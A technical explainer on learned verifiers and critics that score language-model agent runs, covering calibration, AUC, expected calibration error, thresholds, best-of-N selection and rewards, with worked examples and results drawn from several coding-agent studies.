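# Verifier scores for language-model agents: calibration, thresholds and what a low score shows

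## Agent runs, verifiers and the numbers used to judge them

A verifier is a model that reads the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and gives a score that estimates how likely the attempt is to have succeeded. Some papers call it a critic or a reward model. Developers use verifiers when checking the work directly would be slow, expensive or impossible. They use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, to stop or repeat an attempt that looks bad, and to reward a model in training. Flawed attempts often get low scores, but correct attempts that take an unusual approach sometimes do too. How much a low score should count against an attempt depends on how the verifier produces its scores and how well they have matched real outcomes.

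### What an agent does

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when other software carries out part of that text as an action, such as a terminal command or a request to a booking system, and returns the result so that the model can write its next action. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines command-line agents by this loop of commands and textual feedback. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or runs out of time.

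A trajectory is the full record of one agent run. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence [o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ], where each o is an observation (the task statement, a command's output, an error message) and each a is an action. The successful coding runs collected for the paper averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens.

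OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a real bug report about kernS, a function in the algebra library SymPy. The function crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because one line uses a variable named kern before it has a value. An agent might search the code for the function's name, open its file and find the faulty line. It then edits the function so that the line runs only when kern has a value, checks that the input from the report now gives an answer instead of an error, and runs the library's existing tests. Finally, it submits a patch, the difference between the old files and the new ones, which may be only two lines long. The trajectory also includes the search results, the test output and any edits the agent made and then undid.

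Tool-use runs have the same structure but produce no patch to inspect. Suppose a hotel guest asks to move a booking from Friday to Saturday if the price does not rise. The agent calls one function to find the booking and another to look up Saturday's rooms. It finds the same room at the same rate, calls a third function to change the date, and writes the guest a confirmation. Success depends on the final state of the booking system and on whether the agent checked the price before it changed anything.

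### Executable checks and learned verifiers

For the SymPy bug, a test can call kernS on the troublesome input and compare the result with 2*x/(x-1). For the hotel, a script can compare the stored booking with the one the guest wanted. These are executable checks, which run code against the agent's result and either pass or fail it.

Somebody has to write the check, though, and a programmer who hands a fresh bug to an agent seldom has a finished test for it. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, add that a pass or a fail is a coarse signal. It cannot separate two runs that both pass, and it misleads if the tests cover too little of the behaviour in question. A learned verifier needs no test at the moment of scoring and can return any value between 0 and 1. (Shum and colleagues stretch the word "verifier" to cover test suites as well, which they call execution-based; a model that scores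 runs is, in their terms, execution-free.)

A verdict from a learned verifier is a prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper on training with automatic checks, describes learned verifiers as opaque and open to gaming in a way that programmatic checks are meant to avoid. Learned verifiers can still depend on such checks. Pan and colleagues ran test suites on their agents' work to decide which trajectories counted as successes, then trained a verifier on those labels. A verifier trained this way can learn the tests' mistakes along with their correct results.

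### From school mathematics to software

In early work on arithmetic, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*) had a language model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school problems and labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. A second model learned from those labels to output the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, the system again wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the second model scored highest. This helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger.

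Some of their side findings also matter for agents. Solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning were labelled correct in the training data. Performance rose with the number of candidate solutions up to 400 and then fell, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large enough pool includes wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the solution-writing model still worked well, which they suggest may be because it relies on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly. If so, a correct solution that looks unusual could get a low score.

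Their verifier scored each solution as a whole, whereas Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scored each step. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and a model learned to predict the labels. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 candidate solutions per question, the step-level model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two models' training sets differed in size and make-up, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, in which step-level labels again gave better results.

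To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities together to get one score for each. This product shrinks as steps are added. Five steps at 0.97 each give 0.86, while nineteen steps at the same probability, the length of a typical run in Pan and colleagues' collection, give 0.56. The longer run scores lower only because it has more steps, not because anything went wrong in it.

Step scoring is also harder for agents. A line of algebra is right or wrong by itself, but there is no obvious correct label for opening the wrong file first or making a trial edit to see which test breaks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that step labels record whether a step is correct, which may differ from whether the model is on the right path. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that for agents the value of a single action must be estimated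 from how runs turn out.

Verifiers for coding agents also weren't useful until the agents could solve enough problems. The best model tested in *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 real software issues, solved 1.96%, which left very few correct runs to select. Two later tests that build on this kind of benchmark now supply much of the evidence on agents.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from Python projects, which software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. An agent resolves an issue when its patch passes hidden tests for the fix and other tests that check that the rest of the code still works. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark because some tests reject correct patches and models had seen solutions during training. However, the verifier studies by Pan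 and colleagues and by Shum and colleagues both use the benchmark.

In Terminal-Bench, an agent works from a command line to produce outputs such as source code, database snapshots, formal proofs and music scores, and a script then tests the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 57.9% on version 4.0, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

### Selecting, thresholding and rewarding

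In best-of-N selection, the agent attempts a task N times and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest verifier score. Pan and colleagues raised their agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0% by choosing among 16 attempts this way. At least one of the 16 was correct on 42.8% of the tasks, so the verifier picked a correct attempt on about three-quarters of the tasks that had one. Only the order of the scores within a task matters, so a correct attempt that scores 0.2 is chosen if all the others score 0.1.

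A threshold is a fixed score below which the developer rejects, stops or retries a run. The score's actual value matters here, because each run is held to the same threshold whether or not there are other runs to compare it with.

When the score serves as a reward, training adjusts the agent's model to make high-scoring runs more likely. Much of this work uses group-relative training, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of other attempts at the same task. Both the low-scoring attempts and the highest-scoring one affect training, and the size of the gaps between scores can matter as well as their order.

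### Ten runs, measured

No single number measures a verifier's quality, because the uses require different things of a score. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a verifier has scored ten trajectories and an executable check has shown which were correct.

| Run | Outcome | Score | Score × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 2 | correct | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | incorrect | 0.88 | 0.44 |
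| 4 | correct | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 5 | correct | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 6 | correct | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 7 | incorrect | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 8 | correct | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 9 | incorrect | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 10 | incorrect | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Six of the ten runs are correct, so the base rate, the share of correct trajectories in the set, is 0.6.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counted as half. Six correct and four incorrect runs make 24 pairs. The verifier misorders five of them, because incorrect run 3 outscores correct runs 4, 5, 6 and 8, and incorrect run 7 outscores correct run 8. The AUC is therefore 19/24, or 0.79. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

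Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies: of the trajectories that score 0.7, 70% are correct. Ten runs are too few to test this score by score, so the usual practice is to group them into bins. In each bin one takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct runs. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each bin:

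ECE = Σ (runs in bin ÷ all runs) × |average score in bin − share correct in bin|

With bins 0.2 wide, the ten runs give the following.

| Scores | Runs | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 1 to 5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.6–0.8 | none | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4–0.6 | 6, 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 8, 9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
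| 0.0–0.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.09, but this figure depends on the bins. If all ten runs went into a single bin, the ECE would drop to 0.01, the difference between the average score of 0.61 and the base rate of 0.60. Scores that are too high at the top would cancel scores that are too low further down. Good calibration also doesn't make a verifier useful for choosing between runs. A verifier that gave every run 0.6 would have an ECE of zero on this set, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it couldn't rank one run above another.

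The remaining measures need a threshold. Set it at 0.5, and runs 1 to 6 get through.

- Precision is the share of accepted runs that are correct. Five of the six are, which gives 0.83.
- The false rejection rate is the share of correct runs that fall below the threshold. Run 8 is the only one of six, which gives 0.17. Some papers call this the false alarm rate or the false negative rate.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect runs that clear the threshold. Run 3 is the only one of four, which gives 0.25.

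With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the verifier also accepts run 8, which succeeded, and run 7, which failed. The false rejection rate falls to zero, the false acceptance rate doubles to 0.5, and precision falls to 0.75.

Unlike the two error rates, precision depends on the base rate, so precision measured on one agent is a poor guide to precision on another. Suppose a much weaker agent produced forty incorrect runs instead of four, along with the same six correct ones, and the scores were spread as before. At a threshold of 0.5, the false rejection and false acceptance rates would not change, and neither would the AUC. But ten incorrect runs would now be accepted alongside the five correct ones, and precision would fall from 0.83 to 0.33.

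The last column of the first table shows every score multiplied by 0.5. The order of the runs doesn't change, so the same 19 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is still 0.79. Best-of-N selection would also keep the same attempts. But the ECE rises from 0.09 to 0.295, because the scores in every occupied bin are now too low. A threshold left at 0.5 rejects all ten runs, so the false rejection rate is 1, the false acceptance rate is 0, and precision is undefined because no runs are accepted. A developer who knew the scores had been halved could restore the original decisions by lowering the threshold to 0.25, but one who had copied the 0.5 threshold from another project would conclude that the agent never succeeds.

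Shum and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real verifiers. Both improved best-of-N selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095 and one had an ECE three times as large as the other's. The worse-calibrated verifier often gave low scores to resolved trajectories, those whose patches had passed the hidden tests, and high scores to unresolved ones, so no threshold separated the two groups well.

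## How a verifier turns a run into a score

Some developers train a language model to score runs, using differing definitions of success, while others use a model without further training. A score of 0.3 from one verifier can therefore mean something different from a score of 0.3 from another.

### The probability of one word

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to read a trajectory and then write YES if the run had succeeded or NO if it had failed. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software can read those probabilities before the model writes anything. With l_yes and l_no standing for the logarithms of the two words' probabilities, the score is:

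score = exp(l_yes) ÷ (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

If l_yes is −0.36 and l_no is −1.20, the probabilities are 0.698 and 0.301, and the score is 0.698 ÷ 0.999, or 0.70. The division leaves out the probability of other tokens, so the score depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Values of −3.00 and −3.84 also give 0.70, although YES and NO then have only 7% of the probability between them. Fine-tuning on only YES and NO makes such a low total unlikely, but it could easily occur in a model without that fine-tuning.

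Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. Suppose the model can't tell a group of runs apart and gives them all the score s. If a share q of them are labelled YES, the average penalty is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is smallest when s equals q. Training thus pushes the score towards the success rate among similar-looking runs in the training set, and that rate depends on how the developers put the set together. Pan and colleagues used 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed runs, so a run with nothing to mark it as good or bad would score about 0.5, even though the agent they later tested succeeded on only about a fifth of single attempts.

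Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers with similar selection gains but different calibration. Both used this formula and 20,000 training runs. The better-calibrated verifier's training data had two correct runs for every incorrect one, while the other's had one correct run for every four incorrect ones. The second mixture would by itself lower scores, including those of correct runs. It may not explain the whole difference in calibration, because that verifier's training data also covered a narrower range of agents and tasks.

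For their final model, SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 runs by three agent models. After removing runs that had failed, were incomplete or contained bad tool calls, they had about 100,000 usable runs from some 170 code repositories. They used tests to label the runs. They also dropped every task that no agent had solved, reasoning that such tasks typically have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes some tasks that were simply very hard.

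SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Its prompt contains the whole run, turn by turn, then the final patch in a separate block, then the question of whether the assistant resolved the user's request. It can read 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Pan and colleagues' verifier. In one of Shum and colleagues' tests, only 12.5% of runs fitted within 32,000 tokens, and a run that doesn't fit gets no score. R4P, another verifier for coding agents, avoids this problem by reading patches without the run. This prevents it from marking an agent down for an odd route to the answer, but also from checking whether the agent tested its fix.

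### Extra outputs and surviving code

Outside benchmarks, there is often no test to label a run, and the user may add a request, change the goal or repair the code by hand. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic mainly on such records from people using the OpenHands coding agent. They divided each conversation into segments, each of which starts with a user's message and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. A benchmark run is usually a single segment.

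To label the segments, Wang and colleagues looked at what became of the code. An agent's work enters a project as commits, which are saved sets of changes, inside a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can merge or turn down. Code survival is the share of a segment's lines that are still there in the merged version:

survival = lines still in the final merged change ÷ lines added or modified in the segment's commits

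Suppose a segment has two commits, one of 40 lines and one of 10. If the merged change keeps 30 lines of the larger commit and none of the smaller, survival is 30/50, or 0.6.

Survival is more informative about a single segment than the merge decision is, since a merge gives every segment behind the pull request the same label. It's still a rough stand-in for correctness, and Wang and colleagues don't treat it as ground truth. A faulty line survives if nobody notices it, and a correct function counts as lost if a reviewer moves it to another file, because their software matches lines by file, type of change and text.

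A survival of 0.6 could be counted as a success or a failure, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training the critic. The first counts only a survival of exactly 1 as success, the second counts anything from 0.5 up, and the third trains the critic to predict the fraction itself. The segment in the example fails under the first rule and succeeds under the second. The first rule produced the critic that ranked real segments best. That critic's score estimates the chance that every line the agent wrote will stay.

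Only 5,349 of the 151,837 segments, about 4%, had one of these labels, partly because Wang and colleagues left a segment unlabelled when they couldn't confidently trace a commit to it. To learn from the rest, they had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, mark every segment for 24 features. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or repeating a failed action, nine concern the user's reply, such as a complaint or a request to undo the work, and two concern infrastructure faults. They showed o3 the segment and any reply to it, but not whether the code had survived.

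The critic is a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with an added output layer, or head. After the model reads a segment, the head turns the model's internal state into one number for success and others for the features. Training compares the feature numbers with o3's answers on every segment, and the success number with the survival label where one exists. The features affect the success score only because all the outputs draw on the same internal state, not through a formula that adds them up. The model card that OpenHands published with the critic lists 25 features instead of 24, plus the success score. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

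How much the features can help the critic learn to predict success depends on the setting. On SWE-bench, runs that o3 marked as incomplete succeeded 21 percentage points less often than other runs. In real use, runs with the same mark did about one point better than others, a difference too small to tell from chance. Noisy outcome labels may hide part of the effect in real use, but the features clearly track failed tests more closely than they track what happens to code in real projects.

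Long runs are a problem for this design too. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the critic took at most 64,000 tokens of input, and longer segments lost their oldest text. At least a tenth of the real segments exceeded that limit. The user's request comes at the start of a segment, so the critic may have scored some long runs without it.

### A written argument and a verdict

SWE-RM and the OpenHands critic read a run once and output a number directly. *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* (2025), from the cloud-computing company Nebius, describes a critic that writes out an argument before it gives a score. Nebius had earlier built a regression critic, which predicts in one pass the value of an agent's action, meaning how well the run is likely to turn out after it. Its score for a finished run is the predicted value of the last action.

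Nebius saw two weaknesses in that approach. A single pass can't examine a difficult run more closely, and a regression model misjudges some kinds of runs, which a search through many runs will tend to turn up. The reasoning critic, a 32-billion-parameter model, reads the task and the run, writes roughly 600 tokens of analysis and ends with the verdict GOOD or BAD. Writing the analysis adds little computing, because most of the computing goes into reading the run.

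A single verdict is only a yes or a no, so Nebius ran the critic ten times on each run, with some randomness in the wording, and used the share of GOOD verdicts as the score. This score can take only eleven values, and it is noisy. If a run has a 50% chance of getting GOOD each time, the standard error of its ten-sample score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or 0.16, so one set of ten verdicts could easily give 0.4 and the next 0.6. Nebius found that selection stopped improving at 20 samples, where the standard error for such a run is still 0.11.

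Tests had already shown which runs were correct, so Nebius could train the critic by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict. The first attempt used mostly failed runs, and the critic soon answered BAD every time, regardless of its own analysis. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect runs fixed this. Nebius then tried rewards that penalized accepting an incorrect run more than rejecting a correct one.

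| Reward scheme | GOOD for a correct run | GOOD for an incorrect run | BAD for an incorrect run | BAD for a correct run | GOOD pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| More precision | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last column follows from the other figures. If a run has a chance q of being correct, then under the strictest scheme GOOD earns 0.5q − (1 − q) on average and BAD earns 1 − q, so GOOD earns more only when q is above 0.8. A critic that had learned this scheme perfectly would answer BAD all ten times for a run with a 70% chance of being correct, and the run would score 0. The prompt also favors BAD, because it includes an instruction to give that answer if there is any reason for doubt.

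The share of GOOD verdicts therefore estimates how often the critic would accept the run, not how often such runs succeed. In an example from Nebius, a patch that resolved an issue in the documentation tool Sphinx got a fairly high score from a lenient critic and zero from a strict one.

### Twenty grades and a tournament

A trained verifier depends on the runs in its training set. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that training by using a general-purpose model, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash in the coding tests. Kwok and colleagues give the model a task and two runs side by side and ask it to grade each run from 1 (incorrect) through 10 (borderline) to 20 (correct). The prompt uses letters for the grades because their probabilities are easier to read. Kwok and colleagues then average all 20 grades, weighted by the probability of each, whereas an ordinary model judge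 would write down the most likely grade.

In an invented example, a verifier grades two runs on a scale from 1 to 5. Run A gets a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, which averages 4.6. Run B gets a 5 with probability 0.55, a 4 with probability 0.25 and a 3 with probability 0.2, which averages 4.35. Rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, the averages are 0.90 and 0.84. An ordinary judge would give both runs a 5, because that is the most likely grade for each.

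Kwok and colleagues had Gemini grade one pair of Terminal-Bench runs 100 times. Ordinary judging on a five-grade scale produced 88 ties and favoured the correct run the other 12 times. Averaging the same five grades, weighted by their probabilities, put the correct run ahead 69 times and the incorrect run ahead 31 times. With 20 grades, the split was 77 to 23. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have favoured the correct run about 56 times, so the probabilities do contain extra information, but using them also turned some ties into mistakes.

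The full score averages over repeats and criteria as well:

R = (1 ÷ CK) × Σ over criteria, repeats and grades of (probability of grade × value of grade)

Here C is the number of criteria and K is the number of repeats. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. With eight repeats, each comparison uses 24 sets of probabilities.

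After rescaling, the two scores become a preference between the runs:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

It makes more sense to treat this figure as a fraction of a vote than as the probability that A is the better run, because its range is too compressed for a probability. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so even a perfect run against a worthless one gets only 0.73. The two runs in the five-grade example get 0.52 and 0.48.

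Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation when there are many runs, so Kwok and colleagues use a tournament. They arrange the runs in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each run appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, which offsets any bias the model has towards one position. The runs with the highest average votes become pivots, and every other run is then compared only with the pivots. With 20 runs and three pivots, this takes at most 74 comparisons instead of 190. The run with the highest average vote at the end wins.

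A run's result depends on the other runs in its tournament. The tournament compares it with them, and its grade comes from a prompt that includes another run, so a different opponent could change the grade. Winning also doesn't show that a run succeeded, because one of the five runs would win even if all of them had failed.

The method also needs token probabilities, which the public interfaces of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide. For such models, Kwok and colleagues have the model write an analysis of both runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the analysis and the runs and supplies the probabilities.

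### Scoring one action at a time

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to score an action before the agent carries it out, which can prevent mistakes that scoring a finished run can't. The verifier, built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, reads the run so far and the proposed action and writes a score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.2, the agent proposes alternatives, the verifier scores those too, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. In the version that did best, the verifier writes a checklist for the action, then scores the action against it in a separate call.

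For training data, Zou and colleagues took 500 successful runs by two strong agents and sampled five possible next actions at each step from weaker and stronger models. They removed near-duplicates and carried out each remaining action from the same starting point. A larger model, GPT-5.6, graded each action based on its result, producing about 30,000 graded actions from 6,000 steps. They then trained the small verifier to predict the grades without access to the results.

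In Zou and colleagues' theory, the ideal score for an action is the probability that the run will succeed if the agent takes it. The grades instead rate the action itself. On GPT-5.6's scale, 1.0 is an ideal next action, 0.5 is redundant but harmless, and 0.0 is harmful or irrelevant. An agent that has already fixed the bug and then needlessly lists a directory is still very likely to succeed, but the action deserves only a 0.5.

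Zou and colleagues use each score immediately and don't combine them into a score for the whole run. Combining them would be awkward because a coding run can succeed after many useless steps. Lightman and colleagues could multiply their step scores because they counted a mathematical solution as correct only if every step was correct.

A single disastrous action would barely lower the mean of the action scores. In a run of 46 actions, about the average in one of Zou and colleagues' tests, one action at 0 and the other 45 at 0.9 would still give a mean of 0.88. Using the lowest score would expose the bad action, but it would also penalize a run in which the agent noticed the damage and repaired it. If the scores really were probabilities of eventual success, they wouldn't need to be combined, because the last action's score would already be an estimate for the whole run. Nebius' regression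 critic works this way.

A verifier can also score the whole run so far after each step, as Kwok and colleagues do to track an agent's progress. On Terminal-Bench, scores tended to rise during successful runs, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between score and step number, where 1 would mean a rise at every step. The correlation was 0.77 in failed runs, so a rising score alone is weak evidence that a run is going well.

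### Passing tests, surviving review and winning a comparison

Suppose an agent fixes a bug with a patch that passes the hidden tests, and a maintainer then rewrites a third of the lines to match the project's style and merges the result. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM to predict test results, and a perfect predictor of those would score this run 1. The score would be 0 from a perfect predictor of whether all of the agent's code survives, which is the target of Wang and colleagues' strictest critic. If the target were whether at least half of the code survives, the score would be 1. In Kwok and colleagues' tournament, the run could win or lose depending on the other attempts.

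Wang and colleagues found a sign of this gap when a critic they trained only on benchmark runs, with test results as labels, ranked real segments by code survival no better than chance. The runs also differed, since benchmark tasks have no user who replies and changes the request, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from the labels.

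## Whether the score can be read as a probability

Developers can read scores as probabilities only if the verifier is well calibrated. Researchers check this on runs with known outcomes. Some verifiers for coding agents give scores that are, on average, within a few percentage points of the actual success rates, but a verifier that is well calibrated for one agent or kind of task may be poorly calibrated for another.

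### Two verifiers with equal selection gains

Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers, A and B, with similar selection gains. The comparison used 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a coding model, at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then sorted each verifier's scores into ten bins to measure calibration.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
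| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Correct to incorrect runs in training | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents behind the training runs | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | Claude only |
| Sources of training tasks | several | one |

B scored an unresolved run higher than a resolved one about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for A. B's scores were too high in some ranges and too low in others, and many resolved runs scored low.

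B could still select well because selection depends only on the order of the scores within a task. The difference between A and B did appear in reinforcement learning, where training with B's scores as the reward eventually collapsed.

The training sets differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't identify which difference harmed B. Still, it shows that a good selection result is weak evidence of calibration.

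### The same verifier on different agents

Shum and colleagues also compared their final verifier, SWE-RM, with Pan and colleagues' verifier and one from DeepSWE, an open coding-agent project. They used runs from three agent models of increasing strength.

| Agent model | Success rate, one attempt | Verifier | AUC | ECE | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands-LM-32B | 37.2% | Pan and colleagues | 0.718 | 0.164 | 41.6% |
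| | | DeepSWE | 0.732 | 0.118 | 44.6% |
| | | SWE-RM | 0.748 | 0.080 | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | Pan and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| | | DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| | | SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | Pan and colleagues | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| | | DeepSWE | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| | | SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

On Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Pan and colleagues' verifier ranks runs almost as well as SWE-RM, as measured by AUC, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is more than four times as large.

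The ECE of Pan and colleagues' verifier also rises as the agents get stronger, which a change in base rate could explain. They trained it on equal numbers of correct and incorrect runs, so a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 for an agent that succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 67% of the time starts with odds of about 2 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the same score means odds of 14 to 3, or a probability of 0.82. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, it means odds of 7 to 12, or a probability of 0.37. This calculation assumes that correct runs look the same whichever agent produced them, and that incorrect runs do too. It predicts that scores will be too low for strong agents, but the table can't confirm this because ECE ignores the direction of errors.

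SWE-RM had an advantage on the two Qwen models because some of its training data came from runs by both. None came from OpenHands-LM-32B, and SWE-RM's expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on that model's runs, at 0.080, though still the lowest of the three verifiers.

More training data also improved calibration, though not steadily. Shum and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.481 after training on 500 runs, 0.158 with 2,000, 0.232 with 5,000, 0.137 with 25,000 and 0.067 with 100,000. The rise at 5,000 is a reason not to read much into moderate ECE differences between two verifiers. Ranking and calibration didn't always improve together. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's runs, a verifier trained on the SWE-smith task collection had an ECE of 0.033 and an AUC of 0.781, while one trained on the SWE-rebench collection had a worse ECE (0.076) but a better AUC (0.814).

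### Telling tasks apart and telling attempts apart

Pan and colleagues' verifier had an AUC of 0.776 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash, yet choosing among 32 attempts by its scores gave no gain over a single attempt. The verifier's short input limit may be partly responsible, since it can't score long runs. The AUC also pools all the tasks, so it may partly reflect differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task.

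Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task equally often, succeeding on 90% of its attempts at the easy one and 10% of its attempts at the hard one. A verifier gives every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task 0.1. The verifier's ECE is zero and its AUC is 0.90, but its scores can't help choose between two attempts at the same task. They are accurate probabilities for a reader who knows only which task the agent attempted.

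*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured these abilities separately. The study concerns an agent's own stated confidence, but the same problem affects a separate verifier. After each action, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model estimated the probability c that it would eventually complete the task. In training, it received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success, so both overconfidence and excessive caution lower it.

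In a simulated household environment called ALFWorld, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the improvement came from distinguishing between tasks. From the first step, the agent's confidence was lower on tasks it would go on to fail, but its confidence was much less useful for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

The length of a run can also inflate a pooled AUC. In Hathidara's recorded runs from three environments, the trained confidence had AUCs of 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had AUCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that those two quantities explained, the remainder had AUCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the confidence contained some other information.

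*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that calibrated scores for individual steps may not give a calibrated score for the whole run. Suppose all ten steps are right in 95% of runs and all ten are wrong in the other 5%. A score of 0.95 for every step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the ten scores gives 0.60 for a run that has a 95% chance of success.

### Scores that only compare runs

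Many reward models learn from choices between two answers to the same prompt, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that their scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to a single prompt. If an answer to one prompt scores 0.8 and an answer to another scores 0.6, the scores give no reason to think the first answer is more likely to be right.

The tournament scores of Kwok and colleagues have this limitation. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five runs on each of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, choosing tasks with both passing and failing runs. Their verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, doesn't provide token probabilities, so it wrote out its grades on a 20-point scale.

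Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, and all were between 0.346 and 0.625. On the median task, the top two runs' scores differed by 0.049. On 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02, so a slight change in the grades could alter the choice. The method credited a passing run on 24 of the 36 tasks.

Much of the compression comes from the voting formula, which never gives a run more than 0.73 of a vote. Because each comparison divides one vote between two runs, the scores within a task average about 0.5 whether one run succeeded or four did. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept roughly half the runs whether the task was easy or hard. Stretching the scores over a wider range wouldn't turn them into probabilities, because a run's score would still depend on the runs it was compared with.

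### From benchmark runs to real projects

In these studies, accuracy fell most when Wang and colleagues trained a critic on 4,238 benchmark runs and tested it on segments of real conversations with the OpenHands agent. Its AUC was 0.48 on 1,547 segments where success meant a merged pull request, and 0.45 on 1,083 segments where success was measured by code survival.

The best critic trained on real conversations reached 0.69 for code survival, so it put 31% of pairs in the wrong order. Another critic, which Wang and colleagues trained to predict the surviving fraction directly, reached only 0.51, although it also used real data.

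OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) presents code survival as a better training signal than merging, reporting AUCs of 0.69 for a critic trained on survival and 0.58 for one trained on merging. Both critics also learned to predict behavioural features that o3 had marked. For critics trained without those features, Wang and colleagues report nearly equal AUCs of 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging. Each critic also had to predict the outcome it was trained on, so the AUCs don't come from the same test.

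The critic trained only on benchmarks also did poorly on benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-RM had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78 on that benchmark, though it was scoring runs from different agents. The critic's failure in real projects is good evidence against assuming that a critic will transfer from benchmarks to real projects, but a stronger benchmark-trained verifier might have done better.

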